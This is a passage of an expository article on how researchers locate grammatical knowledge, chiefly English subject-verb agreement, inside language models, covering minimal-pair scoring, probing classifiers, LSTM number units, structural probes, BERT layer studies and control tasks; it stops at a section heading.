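# Locating grammar inside language models: probing classifiers, neurons and causal circuits

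## Language models, grammar tests and model-specific explanation

A language model is a program that takes the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to every next word. Current models write grammatical English, although nobody programmed the rules of English into them. Since 2016, linguists and computer scientists have tried to find the internal parts of particular models that produce this behaviour. They train small classifiers (probes) to predict grammatical properties from a model's internal states, switch parts off, move internal states from one sentence to another, and extract small subnetworks (circuits) that seem to do a particular job. Much of this work has focused on subject-verb agreement in English.

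### From a text to the next word

A model divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of a whole sentence:

$$P(t_1,\dots,t_n)=P(t_1)\prod_{i=1}^{n-1}P(t_{i+1}\mid t_1,\dots,t_i)$$

A program that only predicts the next token also assigns a probability to any sentence. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* explains that training starts with random values for the parameters, the numbers that describe the connections inside the network. The model predicts the next word of a snippet of text, an algorithm nudges the parameters to make the correct word slightly more probable, and the cycle repeats trillions of times. Nobody chooses the final values, so researchers have to discover afterwards how the network divides the work.

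Most language models today are transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes how a transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running total kept at the token's position. Each layer then adds to the total, first through its attention heads and then through a block of neurons, usually called the MLP.

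Attention heads move information from one position to another. At position *i*, a head computes a weight for every position *j* up to and including *i*, multiplies the vectors at those positions by a learned matrix, and adds up the results in proportion to the weights:

$$\text{head}_i=\sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}\,x_j\,W_{OV}$$

In "The keys to the cabinet", the model has to predict the verb at "cabinet". An attention head at that position may put most of its weight on "keys", which brings information about "keys" to where the prediction is made. An MLP neuron reads the residual stream only at its own position. It takes a weighted sum of the stream there, applies a nonlinear function to get a single number, its activation, and adds a fixed vector to the stream in proportion to that number.

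After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream at the final position by one more matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts these scores into probabilities. Because every part adds its output to the same running total, the score of "are" is a sum with one term for each head, one for each MLP block and one for the original token vector. A rescaling step complicates the arithmetic a little. Researchers can calculate how much a given head contributed directly to the difference between the scores of "are" and "is". Its indirect contribution, through the later parts that work on its output, is harder to measure and requires an experiment.

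The search space is large even in small models. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) studies Pythia-1B, an openly available transformer with 16 layers, each containing 8 attention heads and 8,192 MLP neurons. Any of the resulting 128 heads and 131,072 neurons might matter for agreement.

The earliest studies used a different design, the long short-term memory network (LSTM). This recurrent network processes one word at a time, updating a hidden state that carries all the information needed later.

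### Why "The keys to the cabinet are" tests structure

Third-person present-tense verbs in English take different forms for singular and plural subjects, as in "the key is" and "the keys are". When the subject and verb are adjacent, a model can choose the right form from the frequency of word pairs. But in "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the singular noun "cabinet" is closer to the verb than the plural subject "keys". Psycholinguists call an intervening noun of the opposite number an attractor, because people too sometimes make the verb agree with it by mistake.

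Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) applied this test to modern neural networks in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*. They gave two reasons why agreement should be hard for a system with no built-in grammar. First, any number of words can separate the subject from its verb, so a model that looks only at a fixed window of words cannot handle every case. Second, the simple rule "agree with the most recent noun" fails whenever that noun is an attractor. The rule "agree with the first noun" fails on other sentences. The next verb is plural after "The toys of the boy" but singular after "The toys that the boy", where "boy" is the subject of its own verb.

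Linzen and colleagues collected about 1.35 million sentences from Wikipedia and trained an LSTM with 50 hidden units on 9% of them. The network received the words up to the verb and had to output "singular" or "plural". It made errors in only 0.83% of cases, but most sentences are easy, so even a version that received only the common nouns, in order, made just 4.2% errors. According to *What can linguistics and deep learning contribute to each other?* (2018), 95% of the agreement cases in the Wikipedia corpus contain no attractor and only 0.25% contain three or more. When the last noun before the verb was an attractor, the full network's errors rose to 6.5% for singular subjects and 5.4% for plural ones. With four attractors they reached 17.6%, while the nouns-only network did worse than chance. The full network had therefore learned a fair amount about which noun was the subject, but this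 knowledge was fragile. When the attractor was in a relative clause without an introductory "that", as in "The landmarks this article lists here are", a quarter of its answers were wrong.

These results all came from a network trained on the test task itself. An LSTM of the same size trained only to predict the next word had an overall error rate of 6.78% and did worse than chance on the hardest sentences. A much larger language model from Google, with about a billion parameters, erred on 28.5% of sentences with a single attractor. Linzen and colleagues concluded that predicting words was not enough to teach a network this kind of dependency.

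Two studies overturned that conclusion about two years later. In *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) trained LSTMs on next-word prediction alone but searched carefully over network sizes and training settings. On the 2016 test sentences, their English model did far better than Google's and came close to the network trained explicitly on number. Kuncoro, Dyer and colleagues (2018) similarly found in *LSTMs Can Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies Well, But Modeling Structure Makes Them Better* that the networks succeed if they have enough capacity.

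Gulordava and colleagues also tested the networks on nonsense sentences, because meaning can reveal the right verb form. In "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark", a model can pick the right form just from knowing that dogs bark and neighbourhoods do not. The team replaced the content words with random ones of the same grammatical type, producing sentences such as "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". In Italian, the networks' accuracy fell from 92.1% on the original sentences to 85.5% on the nonsense ones, while Italian speakers' accuracy fell from 94.5% to 88.4%. English was the hardest of the four languages for the networks, at 81.0% and 74.1%, although the English test used only 41 original sentences.

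### Scoring a minimal pair

Checking whether a model gives grammatical sentences a high probability and ungrammatical ones a low probability is not a reliable test of its grammar. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* that a sentence's probability depends both on how likely anyone is to express its message and on whether the sentence expresses that message grammatically, and that the first can outweigh the second. GPT-2, an early transformer, gave the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the grammatical "The moons emerge", presumably because people rarely write about several moons.

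Minimal pairs address this problem by holding the message nearly constant and changing one grammatical detail. Some critics object that people can judge a sentence on its own, so a model that needs a comparison must be missing some of the grammar. Hu and colleagues answer that messages differ so much in probability that no single threshold should separate good sentences from bad ones, even in a model that has captured the grammar. Their tests on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese supported this prediction.

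For agreement, the procedure is to stop just before the verb and compare the two verb forms. The agreement gap puts a number on the comparison:

$$\text{gap}=\ln p(\text{agreeing verb}\mid\text{words so far})-\ln p(\text{other verb}\mid\text{words so far})$$

The probabilities in this table are invented, to show the arithmetic.

| Words so far | p(is) | p(are) | Agreement gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The key to the cabinet | 0.20 | 0.01 | ln(0.20/0.01) = 3.00 |
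| The keys to the cabinet | 0.03 | 0.12 | ln(0.12/0.03) = 1.39 |
| The key to the cabinets | 0.06 | 0.08 | ln(0.06/0.08) = −0.29 |
| The keys to the cabinets | 0.01 | 0.15 | ln(0.15/0.01) = 2.71 |

A gap of zero means that the two forms are equally probable, and a gap of 3 means that the agreeing form is about twenty times as probable as the other. In the third row, the model gives the higher probability to the verb that agrees with the attractor "cabinets" instead of the subject. Yao and colleagues pair sentences that differ only in the number of the subject, and they count a pair as correct only if the model gets both sentences right. By that rule, this imaginary model passes the "cabinet" pair and fails the "cabinets" pair, for an accuracy of 50%, although three of its four answers are right and its average gap is 1.70. The rule is strict so that a model gets no credit for always ranking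 the same verb form higher. Early in training, the Pythia models rank the singular verb higher whatever the subject, which would score 50% if each sentence counted separately but scores zero under this rule.

At the end of its training, Pythia-1B got 94.8% of 192 such pairs right, with an average gap of 3.48, so the agreeing verb was typically about thirty times as probable as the other verb. Yao and colleagues traced the remaining errors to sentences with an attractor. When they intervene inside the model, they calculate the gap with the two verbs in the same order for both sentences in a pair. The gap is then positive for "The key" and negative for "The keys", so an intervention that makes the model treat one subject as the other changes the gap's sign.

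Large test collections use another kind of minimal pair, a grammatical sentence beside a version with one error. BLiMP, which Li (2022) describes in *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models*, has 67 sets of English sentences covering agreement and other phenomena. Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025), in *MultiBLiMP 1.0*, built more than 128,000 agreement pairs in 101 languages and tested 42 models on them. Small models do well on pairs like these. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) cites an average of 95.8% across European languages for models with 125 million parameters. Attractors still lower accuracy. Studdiford and Misra (2026), in *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence*, taught invented nouns to two recent models that handle both text and images. The models' accuracy on agreement with those nouns fell as attractors were added, but stayed above chance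 with up to three.

Agreement is easy for language models, which helps researchers who want to study how the models work internally. There is little point in looking for the parts behind a behaviour that a model does not reliably show.

### Model-specific explanation

Scoring minimal pairs requires no knowledge of what is inside the model. Calderon and Reichart (2024), in their survey *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, call a method model-agnostic if it has access only to a model's inputs and outputs, and model-specific if it needs access to the particular model, often including its internal states. Tests that use sets of sentences are nearly always model-agnostic, while probes and circuit analyses are model-specific. LIME, another model-agnostic method, approximates a classifier's decision with a simple linear formula that shows which input features mattered most. Kästner and Crook (2024),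 in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, accept that LIME is useful for some purposes but object that it does not show how the model's internal structure turns inputs into outputs.

Two models can score the same on "The keys to the cabinet" even if one identifies the subject and the other makes the verb agree with the first noun. Testing them on "The toys that the boy" can distinguish the two strategies, but it cannot show which parts of the network carry them out. According to Yao and colleagues, any mechanism for agreement must at least register and store the subject's number, carry it to the position just before the verb, and there raise the probability of the matching verb form. A model-specific explanation would identify which of the model's neurons and heads perform each step.

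An explanation of that kind describes one model and may not hold for another. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, points out that the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so "layer 3, head 1" has no meaning in any other network. Mechanisms in two models might still correspond in what they do, how deep in the network they sit, when they emerge during training, how they connect to other parts, or the geometry of their weights or activations. They can match in some of these ways but not others. Trott looked for heads that attend to the immediately preceding token in four sizes of Pythia, with nine random starting points each. These heads emerged at about the same time, around step 1,000 of training, but their depth in the network varied considerably.

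### Encoded, used, located

Linzen and colleagues took a first look inside their network in 2016 by plotting the activations of its 50 units word by word. They found one unit whose activation followed the number of the subject through "The toys of the boy", then reset at "that" and followed the number of the new subject. Saying that the network handles agreement in this unit would combine three claims that researchers often fail to separate. The first is that the unit *encodes* grammatical number, meaning that an observer can recover the number from the activation. The plot is good evidence for this. The second is that the network *uses* the encoding, meaning that its choice of verb would change if the encoding were different. A plot cannot establish this. The third is that the mechanism is *located* in the unit, which requires that this unit, rather than many units together, carries the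 effect.

*Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) shows that a model can encode a grammatical property without using it. The study tested BERT, a 12-layer transformer that fills in a missing word from the context on both sides. A simple probe could recover a noun's number almost perfectly from the noun's position in every layer. The researchers then erased the information that the probe relied on and measured how well BERT still chose the verb form. Erasing it at the subject noun made BERT worse at this up to layer 8, but did no damage after that. In the last four layers, then, a probe can still recover the noun's number, but BERT no longer uses it at that position to choose the verb form. Lasri and colleagues call an encoding "functional" if the model relies on it and "spurious" if it does not.

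Their attempt to locate the transfer from noun to verb gave a less precise answer. Blocking attention to the noun in any single layer of BERT made almost no difference. Blocking the verb's position from attending directly to the noun over a range of layers reduced accuracy by about 10%, and blocking every position from attending to the noun reduced it by up to about 40%. Most of the information travelled through other words in the sentence, over several layers.

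Location can mislead in other ways. Quanta Magazine reports cases in which researchers had strong evidence that one part of a model stored a concept, yet could change the model's behaviour regarding that concept by editing a different part. In other cases, when a component was switched off, the remaining components compensated for it, so a model can regularly use a component and still perform just as well without it.

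## 2016 to 2020: reading grammar from hidden states

Linzen and colleagues found their number unit by plotting the activations of 50 units and looking at the curves. This becomes impractical in larger networks, and it only works if a single unit carries the property. From about 2016, researchers instead trained classifiers to detect grammatical properties in the hidden states.

### How to build a probe

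Belinkov, in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the method to two studies from 2015, which predicted grammatical properties from word vectors that were the same in every sentence. Other groups soon applied it to the hidden states of translation systems and to vectors for whole sentences, and *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) proposed the same idea for computer vision. Some researchers call a probe a diagnostic classifier. The basic recipe is:

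1. Freeze the language model, so that its parameters cannot adapt to the probe's task.
2. Run the model on a set of sentences and save the activation vector *h* at the words of interest, for example the residual stream after layer 5 at each subject noun.
3. Label each vector with the property, here "singular" or "plural".
4. Fit a classifier that turns *h* into a probability for each label. The usual choice is linear, with a matrix *W* that has one row per label and a vector *b* of constants:

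$$P(\text{label}\mid h)=\text{softmax}(Wh+b)$$

5. Measure the probe's accuracy on sentences that it did not see in training.
6. Train a new probe for each layer and compare the accuracies.

Suppose a model has only two neurons, and training the probe gives *W* the rows (1, −1) for singular and (−1, 1) for plural, with *b* = 0. The activations in this table are invented.

| Subject | *h* | Singular score | Plural score | P(plural) |
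|---|---|---|---|---|
| key | (3, 1) | 2 | −2 | 0.02 |
| dog | (5, 4) | 1 | −1 | 0.12 |
| keys | (1, 3) | −2 | 2 | 0.98 |
| dogs | (4, 5) | −1 | 1 | 0.88 |
| boys (held out) | (2, 2.5) | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.73 |

The probe classifies a word as plural whenever the second activation is larger than the first, and it classifies the held-out word correctly. Neither neuron is enough on its own. Sorting the words by the first neuron's activation gives "keys", "key", "dogs", "dog", so no cut-off separates the singulars from the plurals, and no cut-off on the second neuron does either. A linear probe can therefore find a property that no plot of a single neuron would reveal.

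In most early studies, researchers preferred linear probes because a more powerful classifier might learn to compute the answer itself. From 2019, researchers disputed how much even a linear probe's accuracy shows about the model.

### Where an LSTM loses the subject's number

Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, probed the English LSTM that Gulordava and colleagues had trained on next-word prediction. The LSTM has two layers of 650 units. Each layer has a hidden state, a memory cell and three gates that control what the cell keeps, what enters it and what it passes on. The team trained a separate probe for each of these five activation vectors in each layer, ten probes in all. The training data were 1,000 sentences with five words between subject and verb and no attractor. They labelled the activations at every word with the grammatical number of the sentence's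 main verb.

The team then tested the probes separately on sentences where the LSTM chose the right verb form and sentences where it chose the wrong one. Probes on the second layer's memory cell averaged 91% accuracy when the LSTM was right and 65% when it was wrong. In the first layer, the figures were 76% and 58%. The probes did best at or just after the subject and the verb, and worse in between. This is odd, because the network must retain the subject's number across those words to get the verb right.

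To find out why, Giulianelli and colleagues trained a separate probe for each word position and tested it at all the others. If the network stored number the same way throughout, a probe trained at one position would work everywhere. Probes from the subject's position transferred poorly to later words, but probes from the next five positions transferred well to one another. The network thus seems to use one code for number when it processes the subject and another, fairly stable one to retain it over the following words.

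In the sentences with errors, probe accuracy was already lower at the subject and the word after it, before any attractor had appeared. After the attractor it fell below chance, whereas in the correct sentences it only dipped. A probe with no information would score about 50%, so a score below that suggests that the states now carried the attractor's number in place of the subject's. Giulianelli and colleagues instead took the drop to mean that the number information was gone.

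The team's last experiment used the probe to change the network. They stopped the LSTM just after the subject, compared the probe's prediction with the correct number, and moved the activations a small step in the direction that reduced the probe's error. For a softmax probe with the usual training loss, the step is

$$h' = h-\eta\,W^{\top}(p-y)$$

where *p* holds the probe's probabilities, *y* has a 1 for the correct label and a 0 for the other, and η is the step size, which they set to 0.5. In the two-neuron example, a plural subject at (4, 3.5) gets a plural probability of only 0.27. One step moves it to about (3.27, 4.23), where the probability is 0.87.

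The LSTM then read the rest of the sentence from the altered state. On the agreement test of Gulordava and colleagues, accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% for the original sentences, a gain of only about three sentences out of 41. For the nonsense sentences it rose from 70.7% to 75.6%, which is better evidence because the gain is about 18 sentences out of 369. In "An official estimate issued in 2003 suggests", the agreement gap went from −0.06 to 0.75, while the probabilities of the words before the verb hardly changed.

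The intervention needed the right answer in advance, so it is not a way to make a language model more accurate. But it does show that the direction found by the probe affects the choice of verb. Belinkov lists several later studies that also used probes to edit activations. In the 2020s, many researchers turned to swapping activations between sentences, which doesn't require a probe.

### Two number units and a syntax unit

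In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) studied the same LSTM. They set the activation of each of its 1,300 hidden units to zero, one at a time, and measured how often the network still preferred the right verb form. They tested it on the Wikipedia sentences of Linzen and colleagues and on simple generated sentences, 600 for each combination of structure and grammatical number.

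Only two units stood out, both in the second layer. Ablating unit 776 hurt the network's performance when the subject was plural, and ablating unit 988 hurt it when the subject was singular.

| Test sentences | Unit ablated | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| the boys near the car greet | 776 | 92.0% | 48.0% |
| the boys near the car kindly greet | 776 | 99.2% | 63.7% |
| the boys near the cars greet | 776 | 99.0% | 78.3% |
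| the boy near the cars greets | 988 | 87.2% | 54.2% |
| the boy near the cars kindly greets | 988 | 91.2% | 54.0% |
| Wikipedia sentences | 776 | 93.9% | 75.3% |

When an attractor came between the subject and the verb, ablating one unit out of 1,300 reduced the network's accuracy to roughly chance. When the verb directly followed the subject, or only one or two adverbs separated them, ablating any single unit lowered accuracy by less than 10 points.

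The memory cell explains how a unit can hold a number over several words. At each word *t*, the cell's new content is

$$C_t=f_t\,C_{t-1}+i_t\,\tilde C_t$$

Here $\tilde C_t$ is the candidate content from the current word, and the gates *f* and *i* lie between 0 and 1. If *f* is 1 and *i* is 0, the cell keeps its old value whatever word comes next. Lakretz and colleagues found that both number units behave roughly like this. The input gate *i* of unit 988 opens at a singular subject and then closes almost completely, so "cars" cannot overwrite the value stored at "boy". The unit's outgoing weights favour singular verbs over plural verbs. Unit 776 does the same for plurals.

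The gates need a signal that marks the end of the subject's phrase. To find it, the team fitted a regression that predicted, from all the hidden units, how many phrases were still open at each word, and picked out the units with exceptionally large weights. The activity of one of these, unit 1150, rises from the subject to the main verb and drops immediately afterwards, even if a relative clause with its own verb comes between them. Its connections to the number units are among the strongest in the network. While unit 1150 is active, these connections push the *f* gates of both number units towards 1 and the *i* gates towards 0.

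The evidence for unit 1150 is weaker than the evidence for the number units. Unit 1150 did not stand out when the team ablated units one at a time, so the evidence comes from its activity, its connections, and a drop in accuracy on most sentences with an attractor when the team ablated all the syntax units together.

Lakretz and colleagues also found a cruder mechanism, ten more second-layer units that encode the number of the most recent noun. Ablating them damaged agreement in the easy sentences. The two number units nearly always encoded the correct number, even in sentences where the network got the verb wrong, and Lakretz and colleagues suspected that the last-noun units had outweighed them. This is consistent with the below-chance scores of the probes used by Giulianelli and colleagues. Those probes read all 650 units of a layer at once, so they could have picked up the attractor's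 number from the last-noun units.

The main findings held when Lakretz and colleagues retrained the LSTM with other random initializations and settings. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020) extended the work to sentences with one dependency inside another. Transformers were replacing LSTMs by then, and researchers searched for comparable units in large transformers several years later.

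### Distances in the parse tree

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, asked whether a network's word vectors encode the whole syntactic tree of a sentence, rather than just the depth of open phrases at each word. They used dependency trees, which link each word to the word it depends on, and counted the links between every pair of words. Their accompanying blog post, *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, gives the example "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". In that sentence, "chef" is one link from "was", while "store", the word right before "was", is four links away. Given all these distances, one can rebuild the tree by joining the words that are one link apart.

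Hidden states also have to encode meaning, topic and much else, so the distance between two whole vectors should not match the tree. Hewitt and Manning therefore looked for a matrix *B* that picks out the syntactic part. The squared distance after applying *B* is

$$d_B(h_i,h_j)^2=\big(B(h_i-h_j)\big)^{\top}\big(B(h_i-h_j)\big)=(h_i-h_j)^{\top}A\,(h_i-h_j),\qquad A=B^{\top}B$$

Training chooses *B* to bring these squared distances as close as possible to the tree distances $d_T$, summed over all pairs of words in all training sentences *s* of length |*s*|:

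$$\min_B\sum_{s}\frac{1}{|s|^2}\sum_{i,j}\Big|\,d_T(w_i,w_j)-d_B(h_i,h_j)^2\Big|$$

Hewitt and Manning used squared distances because these gave consistently better results. Squared distances suit trees because they can equal the number of links between any two words. In "The keys to the cabinet are", the links run from "are" to "keys", from "keys" to "to", and from "to" to "cabinet". If "are" is at (0, 0, 0), "keys" at (1, 0, 0), "to" at (1, 1, 0) and "cabinet" at (1, 1, 1), each link is a step of length 1 at right angles to the others. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance between two words is then the number of links between them. It is 1 for "keys" and "are", and 3 for "cabinet" and "are". Plain distances cannot do this for most trees, because a word with three neighbours would have to lie exactly halfway between every pair of them, which is impossible.

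The researchers turn the predicted distances into a tree by choosing the links that join all the words with the smallest total distance. *A Non-Linear Structural Probe* (2021) names Prim's algorithm, a standard method for finding these links. The links have no direction, so Hewitt and Manning trained a second matrix to make the squared length of each word's vector match the word's depth in the tree. The word with the smallest predicted depth is the root, usually the main verb.

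They tested vectors from BERT and from ELMo, an LSTM-based model that reads text in both directions, against human-made parses of *Wall Street Journal* sentences.

| Source of the tree | Correct links | Correct root |
|---|---|---|
| Each word linked to the next, no probe | 48.9% | 2.9% |
| ELMo's word vectors before any context | 26.8% | 54.3% |
| The same vectors, averaged with their neighbours | 51.7% | 54.3% |
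| The same vectors, passed through an untrained LSTM | 59.8% | 64.4% |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0% | 86.5% |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8% | 88.0% |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% | 89.4% |

The most useful comparison is with the untrained LSTM, which is the same size as ELMo's first layer but has random weights. A probe on it still gets 59.8% of the links right, largely because so many English words attach to a neighbour. ELMo's training added about 17 points. Syntactic information also took up only a small part of the vectors. BERT-large has 1,024 numbers per word, but the probe did no better when *B* kept more than 64 or 128 dimensions.

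An attractor is close to the verb in the text but far from it in such a tree. The blog post shows trees from BERT-large for four sentences with progressively more plural attractors, and the singular subject stays close to its verb in every tree. The trees contain clear mistakes, such as "the" attached to a verb. BERT's input also included the verb, so the trees provide little evidence about how a model would choose between "is" and "are".

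Other researchers extended the probe to more languages and annotation styles. Li reports that a single matrix recovered tree distances in 11 languages from a multilingual version of BERT, and that in most languages BERT and ELMo matched one style of dependency annotation better than another. The probe's score therefore depends partly on the annotation style. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) still applies the method to recent models, together with a successor called the Polar Probe, which also predicts the direction and grammatical type of each link.

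### The layers of BERT

Older language software worked in fixed stages. One program tagged each word's part of speech, the next parsed the sentence, and later ones identified names, who did what to whom, and which phrases referred to the same thing. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) looked for these stages in BERT's layers.

Their probe receives only the vectors of one or two stretches of text and has to label them. Given "keys" and "are", for instance, it should answer that one is the subject of the other. They trained such probes for eight kinds of label and measured depth in two ways. In the first, the probe reads a weighted mixture of all the layers and learns the weights $s^{(\ell)}$ itself. The average of the layer numbers under these weights is the "centre of gravity":

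$$\bar E_s=\sum_{\ell=0}^{L}\ell\,s^{(\ell)}$$

In the second, they trained a series of probes that could see layer 0 only, then layers 0 and 1, and so on, and recorded the gain in score $\Delta^{(\ell)}$ from each added layer. The "expected layer" is the average depth of those gains:

$$\bar E_\Delta=\frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\ell\,\Delta^{(\ell)}}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\Delta^{(\ell)}}$$

If the score were 0.80 at layer 0, 0.88 with layer 1 added and 0.92 with layer 2 added, the expected layer would be (1 × 0.08 + 2 × 0.04) / 0.12, or about 1.3. The calculation excludes the initial 0.80, which is available without any context.

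In the 24-layer BERT-large, parts of speech came first on both measures, then phrases, dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which phrases refer to the same thing). The general order was the same in the 12-layer version. Information about syntax was concentrated in a few layers, while information about meaning was spread over nearly all of them.

The two measures gave different locations for the stages. Most gains in score came in layers 1 to 7, but the probes put most of their weight on layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues suggest that the model resolves the many easy cases early, using shallow cues, and the hard ones in later layers. The results are therefore more reliable for the order of the stages than for the exact layers where they occur.

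The order also holds only on average. Tenney and colleagues report that in "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes identify Toronto as the one being beaten by layer 2 or 3, but switch from labelling it a place to labelling it an organisation only between layers 3 and 7. Here the semantic role came before the type of name, the reverse of their order in the classical pipeline. Because each layer has a separately trained probe, some of these changes may come from the probes and not from BERT.

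A year later, Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) more strongly challenged the picture of BERT as a series of separate stages in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*. They gave one probe all the layers at once and checked which layers its most important neurons came from. In ELMo and two other models, each task drew mainly on a few layers, with simple properties lower down and syntax higher up. In BERT, the important neurons were spread over every layer, though the final layers still contributed most to the most demanding syntactic task. The results still supported a rough progression from word-level to sentence-level information. Lasri and colleagues later showed, for grammatical number, that a probe can succeed at layers where the model no longer uses the information.

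### Ranking neurons by a probe's weights

Durrani and colleagues identified important neurons using a method from *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018). A linear probe multiplies each neuron's activation by a weight, so a neuron with a large positive or negative weight can strongly affect the probe's output. "Neuron" here means one coordinate of a layer's output. BERT-base has 9,984 neurons, with 768 in each of 13 layers, counting the initial word vectors as a layer.

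Weights are a poor guide if neurons duplicate one another. When two neurons always have the same activation, a probe can put all the weight on either one or split it between them, and its predictions will be identical. Durrani and colleagues dealt with this by adding two penalties to the probe's training loss:

$$\mathcal L(\theta)=-\sum_i\log P_\theta(t_i\mid w_i)+\lambda_1\lVert\theta\rVert_1+\lambda_2\lVert\theta\rVert_2^2$$

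The λ₁ term adds up the absolute values of the weights and pushes most of them to zero, which favours a few specialised neurons. The λ₂ term adds up the squared weights and favours sharing the weight among neurons that behave alike. The researchers searched for values of λ₁ and λ₂ that made the top-ranked neurons much more useful to the probe than the bottom-ranked ones without lowering its accuracy much.

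For parts of speech in BERT, the probe scored 96.0% using all the neurons. When the researchers zeroed all but the top-ranked 20%, it still scored 90.2%, compared with 28.5% for a random 20% and 16.9% for the bottom 20%. A new probe trained on only the top 400 neurons scored 95.9%. Richer syntax was harder to localize. For labels that state which phrases each word can combine with, the probe scored 75.1% with the top 20% and 71.1% with a random 20%, so the ranking made little difference, and matching the full probe took 1,500 neurons.

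Unlike Lakretz and colleagues, Durrani and colleagues zeroed the probe's inputs and left BERT itself unchanged. Their results show which neurons encode a part of speech, but not whether BERT uses them.

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, tested that in multilingual BERT. They compared the ranking by linear weights with two others. One came from a probe that models each neuron's activations as a bell curve, and the other used no probe, ordering neurons by how much their average activation differs between, say, singular and plural words. Zeroing neurons was not very informative, since in most cases about 400 of the 768 in layer 2 could be zeroed without affecting the model's output. So they shifted the top-ranked neurons from the singular average towards the plural one, or the reverse, and counted how often the model then produced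 the right word in the wrong form.

Shifting 80 last-layer neurons from the probe-free ranking did this for grammatical number in Spanish in 40% of cases. The rate was 23% with 150 neurons from the linear-weight ranking and 16% with 140 from the bell-curve ranking. Yet the bell-curve probe was generally the most accurate of the classifiers, partly because it memorised which words carried which label.

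## 2019 to 2025: what a probe's accuracy shows

A probe learns from labelled examples, so part of its success may come from its own training and not from the language model. Some of the accuracy of the bell-curve probe that Antverg and Belinkov tested came from memorising words, and larger classifiers can memorise far more. If a model's activations preserve which words a sentence contains, a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any labelling of those words, whether or not the model uses that labelling. From 2019, researchers tried to separate the probe's contribution from the model's, and asked whether the properties a probe can find affect the model's behaviour.

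### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each probe a second task that contained no grammar. The real task was to label every word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they drew a random label for each distinct word and used it wherever that word occurred. If "keys" happened to draw "adverb", it counted as an adverb in every sentence. Hewitt and Liang made up these labels themselves, so the language model cannot have learned them. A probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

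$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on the real labels}-\text{accuracy on the control labels}$$

They did the same for a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on. In the control version, each distinct word always points to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. All the probes in this table read the first LSTM layer of ELMo. A bilinear probe is the equivalent of a linear probe for pairs of words.

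| Task | Probe | Real labels | Control labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Part of speech | One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| Dependency | Bilinear | 89.0% | 82.4% | 6.6 |
| Dependency | One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 92.3% | 93.0% | −0.7 |
| Dependency | Two hidden layers, 1,000 units each | 93.9% | 92.0% | 1.9 |

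For parts of speech, a hidden layer of 1,000 units added 0.1 points on the real labels and 21.6 on the random ones, so the probe used nearly all the extra capacity to memorise. Dropout, the usual way to restrain a probe, did not help, but shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units did. The dependency results are harder to interpret, because hidden layers added three to five points on the real task, and Hewitt and Liang accept that ELMo may encode some information about trees in a form that a bilinear probe cannot extract. Low selectivity is a reason to distrust a score, but it does not prove that the probe memorised the answers.

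The errors illustrate how a probe can learn the task itself. The probe with a hidden layer often mislabelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, a mistake the linear probe made much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the larger probe found signs of "plural" and "proper noun" separately and combined them itself.

Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. The linear probe's part-of-speech accuracy was slightly higher on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but its selectivity was lower on the first (26.0) than on the second (31.4). The first layer's small advantage in accuracy may come from individual words being easier to recognise there, rather than from a better representation of parts of speech.

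Control tasks also have problems. The probe in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) got 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels, which made it look like the least selective probe in the study, although the other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on a random task must come from the probe alone, since activations that identify the word already supply half of the solution. Belinkov adds that control tasks suit properties of words but are hard to extend to properties of whole sentences.

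Researchers still use the idea and adapt it to the shortcuts a probe might use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a probe might detect only how far along a chain of reasoning an activation came from, so one of the paper's controls gives every activation at the same position the same random label.

### Counting the bits

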